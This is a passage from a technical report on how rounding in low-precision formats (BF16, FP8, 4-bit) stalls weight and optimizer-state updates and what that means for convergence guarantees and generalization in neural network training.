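τ ≤ u/2

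and the last bit of the weight with the largest ratio is 0. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, as before. Dividing by 2^e makes half a spacing equal to u/2 for a weight of any size, so the condition just requires every update to be at most half a spacing. The last bit matters only for ties.

One example uses gradient descent to minimize (x − 1024)² in an 8-bit format with two fraction bits. The format can represent 1024 exactly, but from the eighth step on, τ is 0.046, which is below u/2 = 0.0625, so the update is too small to change x. As a result, x gets near the optimum but does not reach it.

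With a step size of 0.1, x can stop at 768 even though the minimum is at 1024. The gradient at 768 is 2 × (768 − 1024) = −512, so the update is 51.2, which rounds to 48. Adding 48 gives 816, which lies between two neighbouring numbers in the format, 768 and 896. It is closer to 768, so x stays there.

A smaller step size makes this worse. With t = 0.05, x stops at 512, twice as far from the optimum. The gradient of this function is twice the distance to 1024, so the update is 2t times the distance, and it falls below half a spacing sooner when t is small. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for smooth loss functions with a solution that fits every training example. With round-to-nearest, the weights cannot get closer to the solution than a certain distance, unless they start closer. That distance grows as the precision or the learning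 rate falls, and as the smallest weight in the solution gets larger. In exact arithmetic, lowering the learning rate usually helps noisy training settle closer to a solution, so most training runs lower it towards the end, and stalling is therefore worst in that phase.

### Keeping small weight updates

Zamirai and colleagues also trained real networks with 16-bit numbers throughout, including the weights and the optimizer's moving averages. On a language task with the model BERT, round-to-nearest gave 7 points lower validation accuracy than 32-bit training. When they kept the weights in 32 bits and left everything else in 16 bits with round-to-nearest, accuracy matched 32-bit training, so almost all of the loss in accuracy came from rounding the weights after each update.

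The 32-bit weights in this test act as master weights, like the FP32 copy in NVIDIA's recipe. With updates of 0.003, the master copy goes from 1 to 1.003 and then to 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078 in the BF16 copy. FP32 weights can stall too, but only when the update is below about 0.000006% of the weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the master copy takes an extra 28 GB of memory, twice as much as the BF16 weights.

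Stochastic rounding needs no extra copy of the weights, and it matched 32-bit training in five of the seven applications that Zamirai and colleagues tried. Compensated summation, which carries the lost part of each update forward, closed the remaining gaps, but it stores a second 16-bit number for every weight.

Xia and colleagues got similar results when they trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier entirely in the 8-bit format. With round-to-nearest, training stopped making progress after about 10 passes over the data. With stochastic rounding, the classifier ended with a slightly higher test error than in FP32. They then biased the random choice toward the direction that lowers the loss. With this bias, the classifier reached the FP32 error in a little over 80 passes instead of 150, because updates of less than half a spacing became larger steps. Too much bias made the weights jump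 over the optimum. Their proofs cover only convex functions, which have no separate local minima to get caught in, and neural networks are not convex.

### Moving averages that rarely change

Adam's average of squared gradients, often called the second moment, is even more prone to stalling than a weight. Each step changes this average, v, by

(1 − β₂)(g² − v)

and with the common setting β₂ = 0.999 that is a thousandth of the difference between the new squared gradient and the old average. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, used this to predict how often v stalls.

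They assume that a weight's gradient varies like a normal distribution around zero for a while, so that v settles near the average of g². Write z for g² divided by that average. The change in v is then 0.001 × (z − 1) × v. In BF16 the gap between adjacent numbers is between 0.39% and 0.78% of the number, and they use a representative value of 0.54%. Half of that is 0.27%. The average stalls if

0.001 × |z − 1| < 0.0027

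which means |z − 1| < 2.71. Since z cannot be negative, this comes down to z < 3.71, or a gradient less than 1.93 times its typical size. A normally distributed gradient meets that condition 94.6% of the time. In the 8-bit format E4M3 the spacing is 16 times wider, so the gradient would have to exceed 6.7 times its typical size to change v. That would happen less than once in ten billion steps.

The scale of the gradients cancels out of the calculation, because doubling every gradient quadruples g², v and the spacing of v. The prediction should therefore hold for any model with the same β₂ and number format. Topollai and Choromanska checked it in seven language models with 60 million to 7 billion weights, but ran the largest ones for only a few thousand steps.

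| Format and rounding rule | Predicted share of steps on which v does not change | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, round-to-nearest | 94.6% | 96.7–97.4% |
| BF16, stochastic | 82.5% | 81.2–82.5% |
| FP8, round-to-nearest | almost 100% | 99.3–99.9% |
| FP8, stochastic | 98.9% | 98.2–98.9% |

An average with β₂ = 0.999 normally reflects about the last 1,000 steps, because 1/(1 − β₂) = 1,000. If only 5.4% of the updates get through, it takes correspondingly longer to respond, and the figure becomes

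1,000 / (1 − 0.946) ≈ 18,500 steps

That is longer than many small training runs. Topollai and Choromanska present the formula as an approximation because stalls on successive steps are not independent.

The approximation also leaves out a difference between increases and decreases. With β₂ = 0.999, an update can lower v by at most 0.1%, which happens when the gradient is exactly zero. Half the spacing between adjacent BF16 numbers is always at least 0.195% of the number, so under round-to-nearest v can go up but never down. If the gradients shrink later in training, v stays too high, and Adam's steps stay too small because Adam divides them by √v. This probably also explains why the measured share of stalls is slightly above the prediction, since v takes an even larger gradient to move once it is too high.

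β₂ matters as much as the format. With β₂ = 0.95, which some language-model recipes use, the same calculation gives stalls on about 3% of steps in BF16 and about 54% in FP8. With very few bits, a stall can even be certain. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers*, considered 16 evenly spaced levels between 0 and the largest value in a tensor. Half a gap is 1/30 of the range, and a new value can move the average by at most 1 − β of the range. When β is above 1 − 1/30 = 0.967, no value in the range can move it at all. They simulated 1,000 averages of random numbers between 0 and 1, and for β close to 1 the rounded averages did not reach the correct value of 0.5.

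Adam's other moving average, of the gradient itself, usually has β₁ = 0.9. Each step moves it a tenth of the way to the new gradient instead of a thousandth, so it seldom stalls in BF16.

### Resetting the averages

Setting v back to zero lets more updates change the stored number for a while, because the gaps between representable numbers near zero are smaller relative to a new squared gradient. Even so, on the first step after a start from zero, 17% of the averages in BF16, 53% in FP8 and 97% in a 4-bit format kept their old value, because some gradients are exactly zero and narrow formats round small values back to zero. Stalls become more frequent as v grows back to its normal size. In the BF16 runs, the share of updates that stalled reached 50% about 50 steps after a start from zero, 80% after 360 steps and 90% after 700. In FP8 it reached 80% after only 15 steps.

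Resetting too often loses useful averaging, so Topollai and Choromanska chose to reset once the accumulated stalling outweighs the benefit of averaging longer. For β₂ = 0.999, this gives an interval of about 1,100 steps in BF16, 320 in FP8 and 220 in a 4-bit format, which they rounded to 1,000, 300 and 200. They tested the resets on a 100-million-weight model, keeping everything except Adam's moving averages in FP32. The results are validation losses, so lower is better.

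| Storage of the averages | Round-to-nearest | Stochastic rounding | Round-to-nearest and resets | Stochastic rounding and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.155 | – | 3.161 | – |
| BF16 | 3.181 | 3.156 | 3.158 | 3.155 |
| FP8 | 3.193 | 3.160 | 3.159 | 3.155 |
| 4 bits | 3.199 | 3.182 | 3.166 | 3.160 |

Resets helped in every low-precision format but slightly hurt training in FP32, so their benefit here comes from undoing stalls. Stalling also did surprisingly little harm. In FP8, v changes on fewer than 1% of steps, yet the loss gap is only 1.2%. The second moment scales the step size for each weight, and a rough scale is often good enough. In a separate test on a 60-million-weight model, Topollai and Choromanska randomly skipped updates to one of the two averages. Skipping updates to the average of squared gradients raised the final loss gradually, while skipping updates to the average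 of gradients, which sets the direction of the step, destabilized training much more.

SOAP, an optimizer that keeps several more moving averages than Adam, was more sensitive. Its loss in FP8 was 4.15 with round-to-nearest and 3.23 with stochastic rounding and resets.

Stochastic rounding in FP8 still leaves v unchanged on almost 99% of steps, but it recovers most of the loss. Because stochastic rounding is unbiased, the expected value of v follows the exact moving average however rarely the stored number changes. The formula for the stretched average would give about 90,000 steps here, which is misleading because the stretching is a problem of round-to-nearest, where lost updates are never recovered.

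### Bias, noise and dithering

The recursion in the previous section, with λ = β, leads to the same conclusion. A steady bias builds up to 1/(1 − β) times its size, but *BReD* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the typical size of the random error grows only by a factor of 1/√(1 − β²). These factors are 1,000 and about 22 for β = 0.999, and 20 and about 3 for β = 0.95. Removing the bias is therefore the first priority, though the noise can still be too large.

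To check the formula, they trained a 120-million-weight model with Adam and kept extra copies of one layer's second moment. They updated and rounded each copy at every step but did not use it in training. With round-to-nearest, the copy's average error drifted away from zero and levelled off close to the predicted value, bias/(1 − β₂). With stochastic rounding, it stayed near zero.

BReD reduces the noise as well by using an old technique called subtractive dithering. Suppose a number lies 40% of the way from one representable value to the next. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds it to 0.4. If the sum is at least 1, it stores the upper value, and otherwise the lower one. When it later reads the number back, it subtracts the same random number and adds a half:

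- If the random number is 0.7, the sum is 1.1, so the program stores the upper value and reads back 1 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8.
- If it is 0.3, the sum is 0.7, so the program stores the lower value and reads back 0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2.

The errors are +0.4 and −0.2 of a spacing. Like stochastic rounding errors, they average zero over all random numbers, but they never exceed half a spacing, while a stochastic rounding error can approach a full one. Storing the random numbers would cancel the memory saving, so BReD regenerates them from a seed when needed and uses one for each block of 32 numbers.

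Zhan and colleagues trained the 120-million-weight model with five optimizers, storing each optimizer's moving averages in MXFP4. Training diverged for four of the five under both round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding. The fifth, Muon, reached a perplexity of 31.0 with round-to-nearest and 21.7 with stochastic rounding, compared with 17.8 when the averages were stored in FP32. With dithering, all five runs were stable. Muon's perplexity was 18.0, and Adam's was 18.7, compared with 18.3 for Adam with FP32 averages. In models with 1.1 and 3.4 billion weights, dithering raised perplexity by at most 0.3.

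The divergence conflicts with the 4-bit experiments of Topollai and Choromanska, where round-to-nearest made results only 1.4% worse. A likely reason is that they removed zero from the values v can take, while MXFP4 includes it. Adam divides by √v + ε, with ε = 10^-8 in Zhan and colleagues' runs. If v rounds to zero while the average gradient is 0.0001, a learning rate of 0.001 gives a step of 10, which is far too large for almost any weight. Xu and colleagues note that with stochastic rounding, the same rounding error changes the step much more when v is close to zero, because v is in the denominator. They therefore place more of the representable values near zero.

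### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it protects | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | Weights | 4 extra bytes per weight | Memory |
| Compensated summation | Weights | A second 16-bit number per weight | Memory |
| Stochastic rounding | Weights and averages | Random bits, but no memory | Adds noise; unstable for MXFP4 averages |
| Resets | Averages | Almost none | Discards part of the average |
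| Dithering | Averages | 5–16% lower training speed | Largest pre-training test had 3.4 billion weights |
| Lower β | Averages | None | Changes the optimizer |

Resets cannot protect weights, because setting a weight to zero erases its learned value. For averages, low precision can save a lot of storage. In the 3.4-billion-weight model, dithering cut Adam's storage from 25.5 GB to 3.6 GB. It lowered training speed by 5% in that model and by 16% in the 120-million-weight model.

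The simplest change is to lower β, so that each new gradient moves the average further. For fine-tuning with 4-bit averages, Xu and colleagues recommend lowering β₁ from 0.9 to 0.82 or less. At 0.82, the average covers about 6 steps instead of about 10.

### Weights that cross a rounding boundary again and again

Master weights prevent stalling, but a different problem can arise when the rounded copy has very few bits. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights in every forward pass so the network learns to work with them. Rounding has no useful slope, since a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient at the rounded weight and applies it to the master weight as if there had been no rounding.

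Suppose a weight can only round to 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the rounded weight and 0.3. If the master weight is 0.48, it rounds to 0, and the gradient is −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the master weight rises to 0.54. That rounds to 1, so the gradient is 1.4 and the master weight falls to 0.40. It then moves to 0.46, 0.52 and 0.38, and never settles. The rounded weight is 1 on about 30% of the steps, so its average is about 0.3, but the network always runs with 0 or 1. The mean loss is 0.21, while a weight that stayed at 0 would have a loss of 0.09.

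*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (Yang and Aamodt, 2026) reports that many weights in a real network gather near rounding boundaries and keep crossing them. The crossings disturb the gradients of other weights, and the disturbance grows as the number of bits falls. Earlier remedies freeze the weights that cross most often or add a penalty that pulls weights away from the boundaries. Both need tuning, and a badly set freezing threshold can freeze too many weights too early.

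After each update, Yang and Aamodt's method ranks all the weights in a layer and moves each one to the value its rank would have in a bell curve centred on zero. This spreads out the clusters at the boundaries while keeping the weights in the same order. The method took about 4% more training time and lowered perplexity by 2.5 points on average in language models with up to 610 million weights, where weights and inputs had 2 bits or fewer.

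### Stalled weights that did no harm

A high share of stalled weights does not show that training has suffered. Shang (2026) tested this in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* with Pythia-410M, an open language model with about 410 million weights. Starting from a checkpoint late in the model's training, Shang trained it for another 512 steps in FP32, rounded its weight matrices to the 8-bit format E4M3 and continued training in three ways. One group of runs kept the weights in FP32 from then on. The other two groups rounded them back to 8 bits after every update, one to the nearest number and the other stochastically. Adam's averages stayed in FP32 throughout, so only the weights could stall.

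With round-to-nearest and Adam's averages carried over from the earlier training, about 99.7% of the weights did not change at any given update, yet those runs had the lowest loss. The table gives the range over three orders of the training data. The starting loss was 2.4337.

| Weights after each update | Loss after 256 updates | Loss after 512 updates |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2.4266–2.4272 | 2.4227–2.4250 |
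| 8 bits, round-to-nearest | 2.4212–2.4219 | 2.4199–2.4201 |
| 8 bits, stochastic | 2.4471–2.4472 | 2.4556–2.4584 |

Stochastic rounding made the model worse than it was at the start. The ranking after 256 updates was the same when Shang reset Adam's averages to zero before continuing.

Shang's earlier runs, which trained GPT-2-family models from random weights for 10,000 updates, gave the opposite result. Round-to-nearest ended with a higher loss than FP32, and stochastic rounding closed 89% of that gap in one 8-bit format and 92% in another, with two random seeds each.

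The size of the updates probably explains part of the difference. Shang's schedule puts the learning rate in the Pythia runs at just under 0.00004, and Adam's updates are usually about that size or smaller. Near a weight of 0.05, the spacing of the 8-bit grid is 0.0039, about 100 times as large. Stochastic rounding moves such a weight on at most about 1% of steps, but by 8% of its value when it does. These moves average out correctly over a long run, but over a few hundred updates to an already well-trained model they mostly add noise. When a model starts from random weights, its weights have to change much more, and the lost updates slow its training.

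This does not explain why round-to-nearest also beat FP32. The FP32 updates may have been mostly noise because the runs used small batches, and stalling may have filtered much of that noise out. An exploratory test at an earlier Pythia checkpoint, with even smaller batches, is consistent with this. The loss was 2.810 with round-to-nearest, 2.828 with master weights for every weight, and 2.801 with master weights for a random 10% of weights. If every small update were valuable, keeping master weights for all weights should have beaten keeping them for 10%. Shang did not test the explanation directly, and a lower learning rate might have helped the FP32 runs just as much.

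The two sets of runs are also hard to compare because all the Pythia runs in the main experiment started from the same rounded weights, while the FP32 baseline for the GPT-2 runs started from unrounded ones. The Pythia result comes from one model and one checkpoint, with at most 512 updates, and the gap between round-to-nearest and FP32 is only about 0.2% of the loss. This result is evidence against using the share of stalled weights to measure damage, but it is not enough to recommend round-to-nearest for training a large model from scratch.

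A 64-update pilot run with FP32 weights predicted the share to within about 0.04 percentage points, but that prediction didn't indicate which rounding rule would do best. Comparing the losses early in training identified the best rule. Round-to-nearest had the lowest loss after both 64 and 256 updates in all six combinations of data order and optimizer state.

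## What convergence theorems guarantee for low-precision training

In Shang's Pythia runs, round-to-nearest left almost every weight unchanged at each update, yet the loss was lower than in FP32. Whether such a run has converged depends on the meaning of the word, and theorems about low-precision training use at least four:

- The weights settle at a point. In exact arithmetic the gradient is zero there. A stalled weight also settles, but at a place where its gradient is not zero.
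- The weights stay in a neighbourhood. They keep moving, but stay within a stated distance of a solution, or their loss stays within a stated distance of the minimum.
- The average gradient shrinks. This does not mean that the weights settle. With the loss e^(−w), gradient descent increases w forever while the gradient falls towards zero.
- The loss levels off. The weight that kept switching between 0 and 1 in the previous section had an average loss of 0.21 however long training ran, although neither the weight nor its gradient settled.

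### An error floor set by the grid

An early result comes from Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*. They studied weights on an even grid with spacing Δ, as in fixed-point arithmetic, and stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. After each update, the program rounds the weights back to the grid stochastically. For convex losses that curve upward at least as strongly as a parabola with curvature μ, they proved that after T steps

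expected loss − minimum loss ≤ G²(1 + ln(T + 1))/(2μT) + √d · Δ · G/2

Here d is the number of weights, G bounds the typical size of the gradient, and the loss is evaluated at the average of the weights over the whole run. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second is a constant error floor, so the theorem proves only that the loss converges to within that amount of its minimum. With one weight, G = μ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.009 after 1,000 steps and 0.0051 after 100,000, and it never falls below 0.005.

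Lowering the learning rate α reduces the noise from random batches much more than it reduces rounding noise. If the update α|g| is smaller than the gap Δ between representable weights, stochastic rounding moves the weight by a full Δ with probability α|g|/Δ, so the average squared rounding error is at most Δ · α|g|. The squared noise from the gradient is about α²g². Dividing α by ten therefore cuts the gradient noise per step a hundredfold but the rounding noise only tenfold. Training then needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, so the total rounding noise stays about the same.

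Li and colleagues also analysed an early form of training with master weights. For general convex losses, this method also has a floor proportional to Δ. If the loss is quadratic, the floor disappears and the averaged master weights converge to the true minimum.

This result has been stated for both rounding rules, but it needs stochastic rounding. Take the weight from the previous section, which can only round to 0 or 1, with the loss (w − 0.3)². Under round-to-nearest, the master weight rises whenever it is below 0.5 and falls whenever it is above, so with a shrinking learning rate it settles at 0.5. Under stochastic rounding, a master weight w rounds to 1 with probability w, so the average gradient is 2(w − 0.3), which is zero at the correct value of 0.3. The guarantee still covers only the master copy. The network runs with the rounded weight, which is always 0 or 1 and need not settle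 on either.

### Why smaller steps do not help rounded weights settle

Neural network losses are not convex, and in practice master weights work much better than the similar floors suggest. Li and colleagues explain the difference with an argument about small learning rates.

Suppose a stored weight sits on a grid with spacing 1, and 60% of batches push it up by α while 40% push it down by α. With α = 0.1, stochastic rounding moves the weight up on 6% of steps and down on 4%. With α = 0.01, these rates fall to 0.6% and 0.4%. In both cases 40% of the moves go the wrong way, so a smaller learning rate makes the moves rarer but no more accurate. A master weight instead adds up the pushes. After 100 steps with α = 0.01, it has risen by 0.2 on average, with a typical deviation of 0.1, so it has very likely moved in the right direction.

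Li and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that does not assume convexity. They treat the rounded weights as a random walk over grid points and assume that batch noise can push every weight up or down at every point. As the learning rate α goes to zero, the share of time the walk spends at each grid point approaches a fixed positive limit. The distribution of the loss can therefore stabilize while the weights keep moving, but the walk takes longer to reach that state as α shrinks.

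They tested the idea on image classifiers whose convolutional layers had only two possible values per weight. A 56-layer network on the CIFAR-10 image set had the following test errors:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.1% |
| Two-valued weights with master weights | 8.8% |
| Two-valued weights, stochastic rounding, larger batches | 19.8% |
| Two-valued weights, stochastic rounding | 26.5% |
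| Two-valued weights, round-to-nearest | 33.6% |

Larger batches helped, as the argument predicts, because their gradients are less noisy and so cause fewer updates in the wrong direction. In another network, stochastic rounding left nearly 40% of the weights with a different sign from the one they started with, while reassigning signs at random would change 50%. With master weights, the proportion that changed sign never exceeded 20%.

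The theorem does not show how far the weights spread around the minimum, which depends strongly on the grid spacing Δ. For one weight whose loss is a parabola with curvature h, the rounding noise balances the pull towards the minimum when the variance is about Δ|g|/(2h), where |g| is the typical size of a batch gradient. Each extra bit halves Δ and so halves the variance. Weights limited to −1 and 1 have a spacing of 2, while the BF16 spacing just above 1 is 0.0078, so the variance would be 256 times smaller in BF16. The experiments with two-valued weights are therefore weak evidence against stochastic rounding in 16 bits.

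*Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) instead analyzes the average error of a single step, measured against a slightly modified version of the continuous path that gradient descent approximates. This error is proportional to α³ with stochastic rounding and to α with any biased rounding rule, where α is the learning rate. The result is compatible with the random-walk argument, because the updates can be right on average while the weights remain scattered.

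### The exact rate holds until the gradient is small

Xia, Hochstenbach and Massei (2023), in *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method*, replaced convexity with a weaker condition, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality:

‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*)

Here ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient and f* is the lowest possible loss. Under this condition the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum, so there are no poor local minima. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent with a step size t of at most 1/L then multiplies the gap f − f* by at most 1 − tμ at every step, which is called a linear rate. With tμ = 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the gap by a factor of at least about 23,000.

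In fixed-point arithmetic, the outcome depends on how the updates compare with the spacing Δ. With stochastic rounding, the analysis distinguishes three cases:

| Case | Size of the updates | Guaranteed factor per step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| I | Every weight's update is at least Δ | 1 − tμ, as in exact arithmetic |
| II | Every weight's update is below Δ | 1 − tμθ |
| III | Some are above and some below | Between the other two |

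In Case II, each weight either moves by exactly Δ or does not move. Here θ = 2 − LΔ/|g|, where |g| is the smallest nonzero gradient component. As |g| shrinks, θ falls, and the guarantee ends when θ reaches zero.

For example, take Δ = 2^-12 (about 0.00024), L = 4 and t = 0.05. Case I holds as long as every gradient component is above Δ/t, which is 0.0049. Case II then guarantees progress down to a gradient of LΔ/2, or 0.0005, where an update is a tenth of a spacing. Round-to-nearest stalls earlier, once the gradient falls below 0.0024, because the update is then less than half a spacing.

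When θ is above 1, the bound for Case II is better than the one for exact arithmetic because the exact bound is loose for small steps, not because rounding speeds up training. The same smoothness inequality guarantees a decrease in loss proportional to 2 − Lt in exact arithmetic and to 2 − LΔ/|g| with rounding. The second factor is always smaller in Case II, where Δ is larger than t|g|.

The theorem thus guarantees an exact-arithmetic convergence rate outside a neighbourhood of the solution, but not inside it. It also requires the rounding error in each computed gradient component to be no larger than the component itself, a condition that fails very close to most solutions. In one of the paper's experiments, gradient descent reached the exact optimum when the format could represent it and otherwise ended nearby.

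The theory assumes that each gradient is computed from all the data, so it does not cover batch noise. Xia and colleagues also trained a four-layer network that does not satisfy the inequality and saw similar behaviour, but they used low precision for only one operation in each step, multiplying the gradient by the step size.

### How many bits Adam and Muon need

Large language models usually train with Adam or Muon. Their losses are not convex, and no one has shown that they satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. Tang and colleagues therefore proved a weaker result, that the average gradient shrinks. This can happen near any flat point of the loss, including one where the loss is high.

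The theorem assumes training similar to NVIDIA's recipe, with full-precision master weights, except that the program also rounds the optimizer's moving averages whenever it stores them. The largest relative rounding error is q_W for weights, q_G for gradients, q_M for the average of gradients and q_V for Adam's average of squared gradients. The theorem allows all the errors to point in the same direction, so it covers round-to-nearest as well as stochastic rounding.

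In exact arithmetic, the known bounds on the average gradient for Adam and Muon fall like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors for Adam. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps. Tang and colleagues worked out how small the rounding errors must be to keep this rate. For Adam, q_G and q_M must shrink like 1/T, and q_W and q_V like 1/T². For Muon, they state that all the errors need to shrink only like 1/√T.

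Adam's conditions are stricter for two reasons. First, the proof sets 1 − β₂ proportional to 1/T, so in longer runs v averages over more steps and collects more error, which division by √v amplifies. Second, the proof allows the weights to grow steadily throughout the run, and the same relative error causes a larger absolute error in a larger weight. If the weights stay bounded, as they often do in practice, Tang and colleagues expect that q_W only has to shrink like 1/T.

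The Muon condition is too weak for the moving average. The bound contains the term

q_M · β / (1 − β(1 + q_M))

and the proof sets 1 − β proportional to 1/√T. If q_M also shrinks like 1/√T, the numerator and the denominator shrink together and the term stays roughly constant, whereas the last step of the proof treats it as shrinking like 1/√T. For a million steps, β = 0.999 and q_M = 0.0005 give a value of 1.0 instead of about 0.001.

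The recursion earlier in the report explains why. With β = 0.999, a moving average amplifies a steady error about a thousandfold, so if rounding raised every stored value by 0.05%, the average would settle at about twice the true gradient. The overall scale of this average doesn't affect Muon's step, but errors that differ between its entries change the step's direction. The bound keeps the T^(−1/4) rate only if q_M shrinks like 1/T.

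Each extra fraction bit halves the relative error, so these conditions translate into numbers of bits. For T = 1,000,000, leaving out constant factors:

| Rounded quantity | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 40 bits | 10 bits |
| Gradients | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| Average of gradients | 20 bits | 10 bits as stated, 20 after the correction |
| Average of squared gradients | 40 bits | – |

FP32 has 23 fraction bits, far fewer than the 40 that the condition for Adam requires. Yet FP32 is the usual high-precision baseline for training with Adam, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The constants widen the gap, because one of the rounding terms in Adam's bound contains the number of weights to the power 3/2, which is more than 10^11 for a model with 26 million weights.

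Tang and colleagues' experiments show the same gap. They trained a language model of that size for 10,000 steps, for which the Adam condition requires about 27 bits. The loss with 10 bits was almost identical to the loss with 23 bits. With 2 bits it was slightly higher, and Muon did better than Adam, which is the direction the theory predicts.

These runs are a weak test of the theorems. They used stochastic rounding, which is easier to handle than the biased errors that the theorems allow. They also used β₂ = 0.95, far from the values near 1 in the proof. In the Muon runs, Adam updated about 19 million of the 26 million weights.

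The theorems preserve the convergence rate of exact arithmetic only if the number of bits grows with the length of the run. Real formats have a fixed number of bits, so the theorems guarantee only that training gets near a point where the gradient is zero. When only the weights and gradients of a Muon run are rounded, the learning rate that gives the tightest bound limits the gradient to some multiple of √q, where q is the rounding error. Halving that limit takes two more bits. Tang and colleagues call it an open question why moderate fixed precision works as well as it does.

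Muon's theorem also assumes that the program computes the singular value decomposition exactly. Real programs approximate it with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which takes a few matrix multiplications. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence of Practical Muon* that Muon keeps the T^(−1/4) rate with this approximation and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Their proof uses exact arithmetic, so neither theorem covers rounding inside the iteration.

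### Rounded weights and new data

All of these results concern the training loss. A model can do well on its training data and badly on new data, and rounding can widen this gap, called the generalization error. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied this gap for convex, smooth losses with weights on a fixed-point grid. They analyzed how much the trained weights change when one of the n training examples is replaced.

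Suppose each of 100 training examples is either 0 or 1, and a single weight should grow in proportion to the share of ones. The learning rate is set so that each exact update equals that share times the grid spacing, and updates are rounded to the nearest grid point, with ties going to zero. With 50 ones, each update is half a spacing and rounds to zero, so the weight never moves. With 51 ones, each update rounds up to a full spacing, so the weight moves 1,000 spacings in 1,000 steps. In exact arithmetic, the two weights would have moved 500 and 510 spacings. Changing one example therefore shifts the final weight by 1,000 spacings instead of 10.

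Few datasets lie so close to a rounding boundary. If ones and zeros are equally likely, a dataset of 100 examples has exactly 50 ones about 8% of the time, and this probability falls like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. This is why the worst-case generalization error of gradient descent rises from order T/n in exact arithmetic to order T/√n with round-to-nearest. Ignoring constants, a rounded run may need a million examples to get the same guarantee that exact arithmetic gives with 1,000.

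Drawing one random example per step removes this problem, because the replaced example matters only when the program draws it. The sensitivity to one example is again of order T/n for a model with a single weight, but with two or more weights the worst case is T²/n, because rounding can keep increasing the difference between two runs once they differ.

Stochastic rounding also avoids the sharp boundary. In the example above, the weight would move by about 500 or 510 spacings on average. However, stochastic rounding can increase the distance between two updates, and this effect grows with the number of weights. If two updates differ by 0.01 of a spacing in each of 10,000 weights, the Euclidean distance between them is one spacing. After stochastic rounding with the same random numbers, about 100 weights differ by a full spacing, and the distance is about 10 spacings. Shin and Park prove that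 this can make the generalization error grow roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights, which does not happen in exact arithmetic.

These are constructed worst cases, and they do not show that ordinary datasets behave this way. The analysis also leaves out master weights, which avoid the cliff at 50 ones because they accumulate updates of any size. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang, 2026) derives formulas for the prediction error of a simpler family of models under stochastic rounding, which belong with the other loss formulas later in the report.

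### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems assume that no number falls outside the format's range. Tang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that software rescales tensors before rounding them, but rescaling did not save the weight of 0.03 in the earlier NVFP4 example. Such a loss matters most for Adam, whose theorem requires

β₁(1 + q_M) < β₂(1 − q_V)

and a single entry of v that rounds to zero makes q_V equal to 1 and the right-hand side zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing. This is the situation that probably caused Zhan and colleagues' 4-bit Adam runs to diverge.

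The bound on the relative error must also be small. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and both averages in the same format, the inequality requires q to be below 5.2%. Round-to-nearest in BF16 has an error of at most 0.4%, but E4M3's error can reach 5.9%. Muon's theorem requires β(1 + q_M) to be below 1, and E4M3 narrowly fails this condition at β = 0.95. The theorems therefore don't cover 8-bit moving averages at these common settings, although Topollai and Choromanska found a loss gap of only 1.2% with Adam's averages in FP8.

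Smoothness means that between any two points, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them, with the same L everywhere. Neural networks violate this in at least two ways. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and a tiny rounding error there can change the gradient abruptly. Stacked layers also multiply weights together. For the loss (ab − 1)², the curvature in the direction of a is 2b², which grows without limit as b grows, so no single L works everywhere.

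This assumption probably does less harm than the others. Averaging over many examples blurs the jumps, and L can be finite if the weights stay bounded. One of the networks Tang and colleagues tested used ReLU, and its gradients still became smaller as precision increased, as the theory predicts. They mention a weaker condition, in which L may grow with the gradient, but leave the proof for future work.

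Tang and colleagues, as well as Shin and Park, assume that the program computes an exact gradient and rounds it only afterwards. This assumption fails in every low-precision run because real programs round inside every layer, and subtraction can then turn small relative errors into large ones. Suppose a gradient entry is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. BF16 rounds 0.999 to 1, so the computed entry is 0. The rounding changes 0.999 by only about 0.1%, and no number leaves the format's range, but the result has a relative error of 100%.

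*Mixed-Precision Communication-Avoiding SGD for Generalized Linear Models on GPUs* (2026) tracks rounding errors through the sums that make up a gradient, but only for models with a single layer of weights, such as logistic regression. It uses the classical worst-case bound and leaves the √n version for later work. None of these theorems includes the factor by which later layers shrink or amplify an error, so they cannot be used to predict how accurate the gradients of a particular 8-bit or 4-bit network will be.

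## How one rounding difference changes the weights that training reaches

The convergence theorems in the previous section bound the final loss or gradient, but they do not determine which weights training reaches. A neural network has many sets of weights with about the same loss. For example, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give zero loss when the loss is (ab − 1)². A rounding error can therefore lead training to different weights with almost the same final loss, and the resulting network can give different answers on individual inputs.

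### Changing one weight by its last bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then trained it again with the same starting weights, image order and random choices, except that they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

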